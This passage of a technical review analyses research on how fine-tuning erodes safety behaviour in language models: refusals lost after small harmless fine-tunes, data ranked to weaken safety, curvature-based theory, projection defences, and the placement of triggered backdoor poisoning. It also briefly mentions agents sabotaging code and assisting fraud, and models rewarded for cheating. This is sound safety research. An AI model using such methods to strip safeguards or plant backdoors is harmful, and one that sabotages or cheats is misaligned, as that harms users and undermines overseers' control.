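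This could help explain the original contrast. Anthropic had rewarded its models for cheating in one kind of task and then for behaving well in another, so behaving differently in the two kinds of task was consistent with all of that training. OpenAI's health conversations may have included nothing comparable that would lead the model to limit honesty to health. An experiment could test this by adding programming tasks that reward cheating to the other 95% of the data. If this explanation is right, the effects of the health training should then spread less.

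Kutasov and colleagues explain differently why agentic behavior was left out. They suggest that where safety training has little coverage, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training the base model on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories didn't describe the test scenarios. Better safety data hasn't ended such failures across the industry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents.

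### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

These experiments measured how far training spreads, not whether its effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through later RL. But that RL rewarded harmless behavior, so the gradient overlap and timing views both predict this result.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a harder test by fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They compared the multi-domain trait model with a model that hadn't yet been through RL. The table shows how much each score fell.

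| Evaluation | Model before RL | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior guidelines | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait model declined on health almost as much as the model without RL did, but the damage spread much less to other areas. The trait model's scores fell by an average of 0.26 on the two health tests and 0.10 on the other three, while the other model's fell by 0.33 and 0.36. Both models were trained on the same harmful data, so how far training spreads must depend on the model as well as the data.

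Training on bad medical advice did not reward honesty or good behavior outside health, yet most of that behavior survived. This is hard to explain on the reinforcement view unless the fine-tuning caused no reorganization. On the overlap view, the trait model's wider behavior may have either overlapped less with the harmful gradient or had more margin.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the *trait* training provided the protection. The trait model had gone through a lot of RL and the other model hadn't, so RL of any kind might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. They did use the compute-matched baseline in a related test, prompting both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119, while a prompt to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. This suggests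 some benefit from the traits themselves, but prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Giving the compute-matched baseline the same harmful fine-tuning would show whether the benefit extends to later training.

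## Refusals lost after fine-tuning on harmless data

Models can also lose their refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, which, unlike the bad medical advice in the previous experiment, do not resemble the misbehavior they cause. This is hard to explain with a simple overlap view, because the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) drew attention to the problem. The researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. They removed examples containing sensitive phrases from both datasets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. Fine-tuning on the rest still made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

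To find out which harmless examples weaken refusals, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) ranked them by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests a model answers, from under 20% to 66.5%. Ranking by similarity in the model's internal representations worked about as well on Alpaca but failed on grade-school math problems. Fine-tuning on the 100 math problems most similar to harmful examples led to 18.3% compliance, while the 100 least similar led to 47.3%. Similar content therefore did not reliably predict which examples' gradients would weaken refusals.

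### One hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used far less data and didn't need to select it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on random Alpaca examples. They tested both the original models and versions first trained on 256 or 10,000 extra safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples took only 25 steps, with five passes through the data in batches of 20.

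The table shows harmful compliance, averaged over two runs. The columns without LoRA are for training that changed all the weights.

| Model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 with LoRA | 5,000 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
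| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning on 100 Dolly examples had a similar effect, with compliance between 64.5% and 79.6%. The form of the safety training didn't matter much either. Compliance rose from 0% to 67.0% in a Llama model that had been trained to refuse using pairs of better and worse answers.

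How severe the loss appears depends on the benchmark. On StrongReject, the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5% of harmful requests before the harmless fine-tuning and 47.0% after it, compared with 44.8% for the original Llama. On this benchmark, 100 harmless examples removed nearly all the benefit of the extra safety training but left the model no worse than the original.

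The timing of these results doesn't fit the reinforcement view, although refusals did disappear after training stopped rewarding them, as that view predicts. In four of the six models, refusing was the last thing the model had learned, and most of the drop in refusals happened within 25 steps. Training on 5,000 examples took fifty times as many steps as training on 100, yet compliance ended up lower in five of the six models. This comparison needs some caution because the longer training cut Llama's MMLU score to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that impaired may be unable to give a harmful answer.

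With LoRA, compliance did rise with more data in all six models, which both views can explain. The LoRA runs on 100 examples are more informative because they rewarded refusals no more than full fine-tuning did, yet the original Llama model refused slightly more afterward than before.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the same 100 Alpaca examples damaged other abilities, using models they had first fine-tuned on science questions. Llama's science score fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%, much smaller losses than those for refusals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original Llama already scored 92.6% and so had learned the science long before. Qwen's knowledge of a set of news articles is a better match for the newly added refusals. Fine-tuning raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the harmless examples lowered it only to 37.9. The larger loss of refusals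 therefore needs an explanation specific to refusals.

### Is gradient conflict the cause?

Guo and colleagues argue that gradient conflict, meaning negative overlap with safety, is not the main cause of the lost refusals. They fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict instead of random ones. They used two rankings, the gradient ranking from *What is in Your Safe Data?* and the ranking by outliers in harmless data from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025).

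| Llama model | Random examples | Least conflict, gradient ranking | Least conflict, outlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict lowered compliance in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points, and raised it by 7 points in the sixth. The rise may not mean much, because the results for random examples differ by up to 4 points from those in the earlier table, although both come from fine-tuning the same models on 100 Alpaca examples.

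Since compliance stayed above 50% throughout, Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss of refusals is, but that general weight drift during fine-tuning is enough to cause it. That would follow if the selected examples had no conflict with refusal, but the rankings show only that they had less than other Alpaca examples. Nearly all of Alpaca may have some, because each example trains the model to answer a request immediately, which it shouldn't do when the request is harmful.

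The rankings themselves may also be poor. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided Alpaca examples into five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. If a ranking works, compliance should fall steadily from the first group to the last. With the gradient ranking that Guo and colleagues used, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B was 33.1%, 27.3%, 18.2%, 37.6% and 26.7%. With the outlier ranking, compliance was highest for the first group (77.3%), but second highest for the fourth (56.4%).

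Wang and colleagues' own score did much better. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on safe ones, and recorded how the weights moved each time. An example scores high if a training step on it moves the weights more toward the unsafe copy than toward the safe one. To keep short answers from scoring too high, they scaled the step to the same length in each part of the network. With this score, compliance across the five groups was 65.8%, 27.3%, 25.5%, 9.6% and 0.4%.

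This comes close to the experiment needed to distinguish the two views. All five groups had the same number of examples and the same LoRA training, so refusals went unrewarded for the same length of time in each. Even so, the resulting models ranged from refusing nearly all harmful requests to giving harmful answers to most of them.

A defender of the reinforcement view could reply that the lowest-ranked examples may have strengthened refusal, because the score favors steps toward the safe copy and the standard version of Alpaca includes some safety-related examples. But when Wang and colleagues dropped the safe copy from the score in a test with Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the gap between the highest group (68.4%) and the lowest (3.8%) hardly shrank, though the middle groups were no longer in order.

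Wang and colleagues, however, compute the score at weights where small changes have a large effect on safety. Some of these weights come from partway through a fine-tuning run, so the score doesn't measure overlap at the start of training. When the score was computed at less sensitive weights, the highest-scoring group was much less dangerous, at 38.4% instead of 71.3%. As with the facts that Su and Zhang tracked, overlap at the first step would have predicted the outcome less well.

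Removing the conflict is a more direct test of whether it causes the loss. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared the gradient of a refusal with the gradients of math and coding data at each step of fine-tuning. The similarity stayed close to zero and was negative more often than not. They then fine-tuned models with a rule that removes the part of each update lying along the main directions of the refusal gradient, but only when the similarity is negative. After ordinary fine-tuning on database code, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.5% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. With the rule it answered none, and its coding score was almost the same (98.0% against 98.3%).

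The refusal gradient came from a single example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a one-line refusal. The model never trained on that example, but it ended up refusing more than it had at the start. This could be because the rule does not change steps that strengthen refusal.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using an averaged version of gradient episodic memory and a store of safety examples. With this method, Llama-2-7B answered 0.6% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, compared with 16.0% without it. The model also answered fewer harmless requests on a test of difficult prompts, 67.6% compared with 80.5%, so part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer.

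Together, these experiments make gradient conflict a better explanation than Guo and colleagues allow, but they don't establish what happened in Guo and colleagues' runs, which used a higher learning rate than Zhang and colleagues' runs and damaged the models more.

### Harsh settings

After 25 steps on harmless examples, Llama's MMLU score had fallen from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer would normally reject a fine-tune that did this much damage. The drop also suggests that the lost refusals may be just one effect of careless training.

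Kim and colleagues cut Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6% by changing the learning rate, the batch size and other settings. The model's usefulness score rose slightly. Keeping a running average of the weights during training lowered harmful compliance to 2.7%. The settings mattered as much in other models, but tuning them left higher rates of harmful compliance. The rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% in a small Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in a small Phi model.

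They also added random noise to the weights of a model without training it on anything. Its refusals disappeared while it was still fairly useful, so refusals apparently tolerate less change to the weights than usefulness does. Random noise has no consistent overlap with refusal, so this supports Guo and colleagues' idea that general drift can be enough to remove refusals.

But a long fine-tune on harmless data doesn't always wear refusals away. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a different instruction dataset, compliance was only 0.2%, compared with 18.5% for a similar amount of Alpaca. They found that ORCA resembled a safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but thought the similarity was too low to explain the result. They didn't compare ORCA's gradients with those of refusals.

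Models can also lose refusals with little or no loss of general ability. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model with 256 safety examples lost only 3 points on MMLU while its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 72.4%. Zhang and colleagues used a lower learning rate and larger batches, and Llama's MMLU score didn't fall. Its harmful compliance still rose to 7.6% after training on math, and much further after training on code. Gentler training greatly reduces the loss of refusals but doesn't eliminate it.

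LoRA also helps less than the results for 100 examples suggest. Wang and colleagues' most dangerous group caused its damage through LoRA fine-tuning, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after LoRA fine-tuning on grade-school math. The exact percentages from all these studies are somewhat suspect. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety scores after fine-tuning vary a lot with seemingly trivial changes to the set-up.

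### The routing account

In Guo and colleagues' own explanation, the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn signs of harm into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

A toy model with two parameters shows how harmless data could have this effect. Let *c* be the language model's general tendency to answer and *r* the reduction in that tendency when it recognizes harm. The log-odds of answering (the logarithm of the chance of answering divided by the chance of refusing) are *c* for a harmless request and *c* − *r* for a harmful one.

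| Stage | c | r | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 7 | 98.2% | 4.7% |
| After harmless training | 8 | 7 | 99.97% | 73.1% |
| After a few refusals | 6 | 9 | 99.8% | 4.7% |

Harmless requests never involve *r*, so training on them can only raise *c*. The model now answers most harmful requests, though a test on harmless ones would show almost no change. The gradient overlap with refusal is negative throughout, even though the inputs do not overlap and the model still recognizes harm as well as before.

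Guo and colleagues looked for this pattern inside Llama. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared words that begin a refusal with words that begin an answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the answer words' scores rose earlier and went higher.

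Other work supports this. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable inside a model after harmless fine-tuning, and attributes the lost refusals to a stronger tendency to comply. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. Similarly, pirate training suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

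Two of Guo and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. In one experiment, they copied the final layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one just before it produced its first word, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. This is weak support for their claim that the final layer controls the switch, because the final state almost completely determines the next word, and copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the change had occurred. Their finding that copying the states of earlier layers had less effect is stronger evidence.

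Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, or how strongly refusals respond to small changes in the weights. Safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They treat this rise as the mechanism behind the collapse. However, they estimated sharpness from the gradients of refusal answers, which are small when a model refuses reliably and grow when it stops. The rise could therefore result from the lost refusals. That wouldn't explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurement still gives some reason to look for the change near the output.

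The routing account describes where the model changed, so it seems compatible with gradient conflict, although Guo and colleagues present it as a fundamentally different explanation. Something still had to push the late layers toward answering, and negative overlap is the obvious candidate. That overlap could have appeared only during training, since *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) belongs to a line of work that traces the loss of safety to curvature.

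It is unclear why refusals disappear so quickly. A safety-trained model already answers harmless requests, so training it to answer them should change it little. In the two-number model, the first error is only 0.018, and raising *c* from 4 to 8 by plain gradient steps would take a very long time. Refusals may collapse faster in real models because Alpaca's answers come from an older OpenAI model, and learning to imitate its unfamiliar style produces larger errors. AdamW can also magnify small gradients that keep pointing the same way, and nobody has separated these effects.

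### Repair with a few safety examples

The models' refusals were easy to restore, as expected if the models still recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues gave the damaged models a few harmful requests paired with refusals. Ten of these examples brought compliance back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run.

The repair also took less training than the damage had. Under the reported recovery settings, training on ten examples takes about 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 25 steps at 0.00005 for the harmless fine-tuning. Measured as steps multiplied by learning rate, the repair was about a twelfth the size of the fine-tuning.

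The two-number model suggests why. Once the model answers 73.1% of harmful requests, the error on a refusal example is 0.731, forty times the error that started the damage. Each refusal example also both lowers *c* and raises *r*. With plain gradient steps, repairing the damage would take about 1/250 as many steps as causing it did.

Even without further training, starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. Some of the drop is probably because an apology in English usually introduces a refusal. But the difference between the two models suggests that the larger amount of safety training had left a larger lasting effect.

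A score of 0% doesn't prove that the model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get the same score. General ability mostly held up after the repair, except on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The fully fine-tuned models given 10,000 safety examples lost 10.6 points (Llama) and 13.0 points (Qwen) on that test.

These results support the reinforcement view's advice to developers, since adding a few safety examples after each fine-tune takes very little compute and may restore a behavior that would otherwise be missing. They support the view less well as an explanation. Ten examples can't teach a model what counts as harmful across many kinds of request, so most of what refusing requires must have remained after the harmless training, even though nothing rewarded it.

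Continuing to reward refusal also isn't always enough while other data keep training the model against it, even though replay fully protected the file-deleting model. When Zhang and colleagues mixed safety examples into the coding data, Llama's compliance after five passes was 20.0%, compared with 28.5% without the examples and 0% when they removed the conflict instead. With the examples, compliance rose to 38.5% after 20 passes. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two defenses based on safety examples work well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

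Combining the two approaches seems to need very little data. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), 20 safety examples were enough when the method dealt with conflicting gradients and trained the model to match the original model's full output probabilities. With the usual loss on the example answers, the method needed at least 100.

Safety examples given *before* the harmless data protected the models much less, even when there were 10,000 of them.

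## How curvature can create overlap that was absent at the start

In the two-number model of refusals, harmless training pushed against the behavior from the first step. Later training could also have no effect on a behavior at first and begin to damage it only after the weights have moved. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Max Springer and colleagues argue that this is why fine-tuning on harmless data makes language models less safe. If they are right, a model can lose the behavior even if its developer measured the overlap before training and found none.

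### Sensitive directions

The theory starts from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a behavior responds to changes in the weights. To compute it, researchers take prompts that call for the behavior and find the gradient of the log-probability of each answer the model might give. For any direction in weight space, the matrix gives the average squared rate at which those log-probabilities change. A large value means that a small move in that direction changes the behavior a lot.

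The theory also assumes that the model already shows the behavior perfectly, so the behavior loss is at its minimum. Moving the weights a short distance s in a direction with sensitivity λ then raises the behavior loss by about

damage ≈ ½ × λ × s²

When the behavior loss is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, so its overlap with any later gradient is also zero, even if the later data consists of harmful answers. Springer and colleagues therefore apply a stricter test by checking whether the later gradient has any component along the sensitive directions.

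A random update would almost always pass this test. If 1,000 directions were sensitive in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update would on average put about one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. But training updates aren't random, and the theory describes how they could turn toward the sensitive directions. It has three conditions:

1. **Concentrated sensitivity.** A small number of directions each have a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to almost nothing.
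2. **Initial orthogonality.** The later-training gradient starts with almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training follows its gradient, the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions. The strength of this turn is γ, which counts movement in each direction in proportion to the square root of its sensitivity.

### Why damage grows as the fourth power of time

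Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and suppose the steps are very small. If g is the later gradient at the start, the weights begin to move at velocity −g. The gradient changes as they move, which gives them an acceleration. This acceleration is Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the later loss, which records how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. As with a falling object, the distance covered is

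weight change ≈ −t × g + ½ × t² × Hg

Along the sensitive directions, the first term is close to zero because of initial orthogonality. The second term remains, so the drift grows as t². Weighted by sensitivity, it is at least ½γt². Damage is half the square of the weighted drift, which gives

damage ≈ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

An example with two weights, u and v, is enough to show this. Let the later loss be −u + c·u·v and the behavior loss be ½λv², with both weights starting at zero. The behavior depends only on v. The later gradient is (−1 + cv, cu), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step raises u and leaves v unchanged. Once u is above zero, lowering v also reduces the later loss.

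With c = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves u to 0.1. The second moves v to −0.001, and the third moves it to −0.003. Each step moves v further than the last because u keeps growing. To leading order, u = t and v = −ct²/2, so the damage is λc²t⁴/8.

The table uses λ = 100. For comparison, the last column shows the damage from a later loss of −u + 0.05v, which has a constant gradient of 0.05 in v from the first step.

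| t | u | v | Gradient overlap | Damage through curvature | Damage from a direct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.0125 | −0.06 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | −4 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the behavior loss is a negative log-probability, damage of 2 lowers the probability of the right answer from 1 to about 0.14. Doubling the length of training multiplies the damage through curvature by 16 and the damage from a direct push by 4.

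The first-order formula still works at every step of this example. The overlap is −λc²t³/2, and adding it up over the run gives exactly the damage in the table.

### What the theorems establish

Springer and colleagues call this damage "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions, but one of those conditions is the coupling. The theorems show what happens if the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions, not that it does so in any particular model.

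The paper says damage grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, which has one factor of λ too many. In the two-weight example, γ = √λ × c = 1, so γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct damage of 0.125 at t = 1. Multiplying by λ again would give 12.5. The extra λ is correct only if the coupling leaves out the sensitivity weighting, as it does in the paper's informal summary. In the formal theorems the coupling includes the weighting, and the appendix proof ends with γ²t⁴.

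A more serious problem is that the proof subtracts an error term that can grow as t³, while the damage predicted by the law grows as t⁴. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the predicted damage.

A small change to the example shows that this can happen. Suppose the behavior depends on v + cu²/2 instead of v alone, so the behavior loss is ½λ(v + cu²/2)². At the start, a small change in u still has no effect, and all three conditions hold with the same λ and γ. But as training moves u to t and v to −ct²/2, their effects on the behavior cancel, so the damage at t = 2 is about 0.0002 instead of 2.

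The cancellation occurs because the sensitive direction turns as u grows. An appendix to the paper allows for this turning and adds the condition that the coupling must outweigh it. This condition is essential, and the three main conditions don't imply it.

The theory also describes plain gradient descent with extremely small steps, where the learning rate matters only through t. It therefore can't explain why tripling the learning rate suppressed the Llama backdoors more than ten times faster.

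### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by computing approximate Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can show sensitivity in at most 100 of the 4,096 directions here.

Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 100 refusals and 100 science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27.1% for science. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in the same model's gradients. The ten largest components accounted for 85% of the squared size of the refusal gradient, compared with 45% for math and 35% for code.

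So refusals seem to depend on unusually few directions. It is less clear whether those directions stay highly sensitive after safety training, because Guo and colleagues measured a hundredfold drop in sharpness in their safety-trained models. In the two-weight example, that drop would reduce the damage a hundredfold at any given t, so training would take about 3.2 times as long to do the same damage. But harmless fine-tuning still removed most of those models' refusals.

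The evidence for initial orthogonality is weaker. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites analyses of weights and activations in which directions related to safety overlapped substantially with those related to general usefulness. Zhang and colleagues also found that refusal and task gradients conflicted more often than not. If later training affects refusals from the start, curvature may add to the damage but isn't needed to explain it.

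Springer and colleagues computed an *overlap score* from the final weight change instead of measuring the curvature coupling, which they said would take too much computation. The score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change and F is the Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning. This is twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a language model rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

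| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
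| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the first three datasets. It did not clearly separate the chosen Alpaca examples from the harmless data, although the Alpaca examples made Llama almost as harmful as the bad advice did. This is awkward for the theory, which is meant to explain how innocent-looking data can damage safety. The bad advice is a much easier case because it directly teaches the model to give harmful answers.

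With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning becomes a poor guide. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score does not measure. They don't test either explanation. Two of the LoRA runs left Llama's harmfulness essentially unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11, so fine-tuning doesn't always do measurable damage.

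Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that curvature was responsible. The score measures how far the weights ended up along the sensitive directions, and a gradient that overlapped with those directions from the first step could have moved them just as far. The score also can't be computed until fine-tuning finishes, so a developer can use it as a warning before a safety test but not before training.

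Telling the two causes apart requires measurements during training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved toward those of a copy trained on harmful answers. This drift was fast at first and then slowed. The theory predicts a slow start followed by acceleration, so the early drift looks more like a direct push.

The damage did come late. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift grew from 0 to 6, then fell below 1 after the drift had slowed. Wang and colleagues think the model tolerates a moderate amount of drift and then fails quickly, much like using up a margin. Their directions aren't the most sensitive ones in a Fisher matrix, so this is only a partial test.

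Testing the coupling directly may take less computation than Springer and colleagues suggest. Computing all of H is impossible for a large model, but the theory uses only Hg, the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. Researchers can estimate Hg by computing the gradient on the same data before and after a small step in that direction. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (−1, 0) at the start and (−1, 0.01) after u has moved to 0.1. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives (0, 0.1), whose second entry is c. Rounding errors could make this harder in a real model, but researchers could try it on the seven datasets and compare the estimate with the overlap score.

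### Protecting the sensitive directions during training

Like orthogonal gradient descent, some methods use projection to remove the part of each update along the sensitive directions. The simplest version computes those directions once. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes them with the original model, applies the same projection throughout fine-tuning, and also constrains the model's activations.

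Springer and colleagues argue that a fixed projection gives only temporary protection, but their main theorems don't show this because they describe training without any projection. If the projection removes every change to v, curvature can't move v, however strong the coupling is. A fixed projection fails when the sensitive directions rotate, because it keeps protecting the old ones.

The two versions of the example show the difference. The table gives the damage at t = 2, assuming very small steps.

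| What the behavior depends on | No projection | Fixed projection | Projection updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| v + cu²/2 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the fixed projection *causes* the damage. It holds v at zero while u grows, which prevents the change in v that would have canceled the effect of u. Updating the projection solves this problem because the updated projection accounts for the behavior's new sensitivity to u.

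The rule that Zhang and colleagues tested on refusals recalculates the refusal gradient at every step, so it can follow such turning. They proved that if the projection is accurate, each step can raise the safety loss by at most ½ × L × η² × (length of the projected gradient)², where η is the learning rate and L is a limit on the curvature of the safety loss. If the learning rate times the number of steps is fixed at t, the run takes t/η steps, so the limit on the total increase in safety loss is roughly proportional to η. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would therefore roughly halve that limit. The proof covers plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling can put back part of what the projection removed.

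Their method still held up in long runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on database code for 20 passes raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests to 45.0%, but with the projection, compliance quickly approached zero. In a five-pass run on 100 harmful examples, compliance reached 95.5% without the method and 1.9% with it. Protecting ten directions was enough, and protecting 100 or more noticeably reduced math accuracy. In another test, the method increased computing time by about 28%, so frequent updates need not make training much slower.

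Other methods update less often. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training. It refreshes the protected directions at a fixed step interval, so its first-order guarantee weakens as those directions go out of date. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) penalizes movement in a set of directions chosen at the start and updates each direction's weight every 50 steps. These updates can change how strongly the penalty protects each direction but can't add a new one.

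In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) updated the directions only between datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on medicine, then law, then code, and measured safety with a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA training, to 64.8 with 10% safety examples mixed into each dataset, and to 85.2 with their method.

This isn't a clean test of projection, because the method also trains the model to keep its old answers on safety prompts and replays safety examples if a check finds that refusals have declined. Guo, Wu and Yiu added the check because they expected changes to shared parts of the network to affect safety indirectly, even with the projection. The check triggered replay in 3 of 15 fine-tuning runs, mostly runs on code.

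### Overlap along the whole path

Curvature is another reason to reject the simplest overlap view, which is based only on overlap at the start of training. The view has to include overlap along the whole training path. That version accounts for the two-weight example exactly, but it is harder to use because nobody knows the whole path before the run.

It also makes the length of training matter. In the example, only a sixteenth of the damage has occurred halfway through the run, so a behavior could pass a test at that point and fail one at the end. This resembles what the reinforcement view predicts for a neglected behavior, but there is no abrupt reorganization. If the coupling c is zero, u can grow throughout training without harming the behavior.

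In the theory, t measures the amount of later training, not the behavior's age, so a single long run can badly damage a behavior that the model learned immediately before it.

Continued training on the behavior also helps in this example. If developers add the behavior loss to the later loss with a weight of 0.1, v reaches about −0.019 at t = 2 instead of −0.2, and the damage falls from 2 to about 0.02.

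## Behaviors taught at different points in training

In most of the experiments so far, the later training began soon after the model learned the behavior, so they can't show whether older behaviors are more fragile. Other teams have taught a behavior at different points in training, or tracked it through other training. Timing affected the outcome in several of these experiments, but its effect is hard to isolate.

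### Why early and late teaching are hard to compare

Suppose a developer can put a set of safety examples in either the first or the last tenth of a training run, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The first tenth accounts for 19% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth for 1%. If the gradients were the same size, the early examples would move the weights 19 times as far as the late ones. But 81% of the summed learning rate would come after the early examples, and none after the late ones.

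Early teaching therefore has a stronger effect, but more training follows that could weaken it. A fair test of whether a behavior's age affects its persistence would teach the behavior to the same strength early in one model and late in another, then give both models the same further training at the same learning rate.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the learning rate can distort a comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions and a set of harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests came with refusals, and the other half contained a trigger and came with harmful answers. The researchers put the whole harmful set at the start of the run, put it at the end, or shuffled it through the harmless data.

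At a constant learning rate, putting 100 or more triggered examples at the end of the run worked very well, while putting them at the beginning mostly failed. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, putting them at the end failed too. Shuffling the triggered examples in with the harmless ones worked best under both schedules, as we'd expect if triggered examples later in the run repaired the damage from harmless ones.

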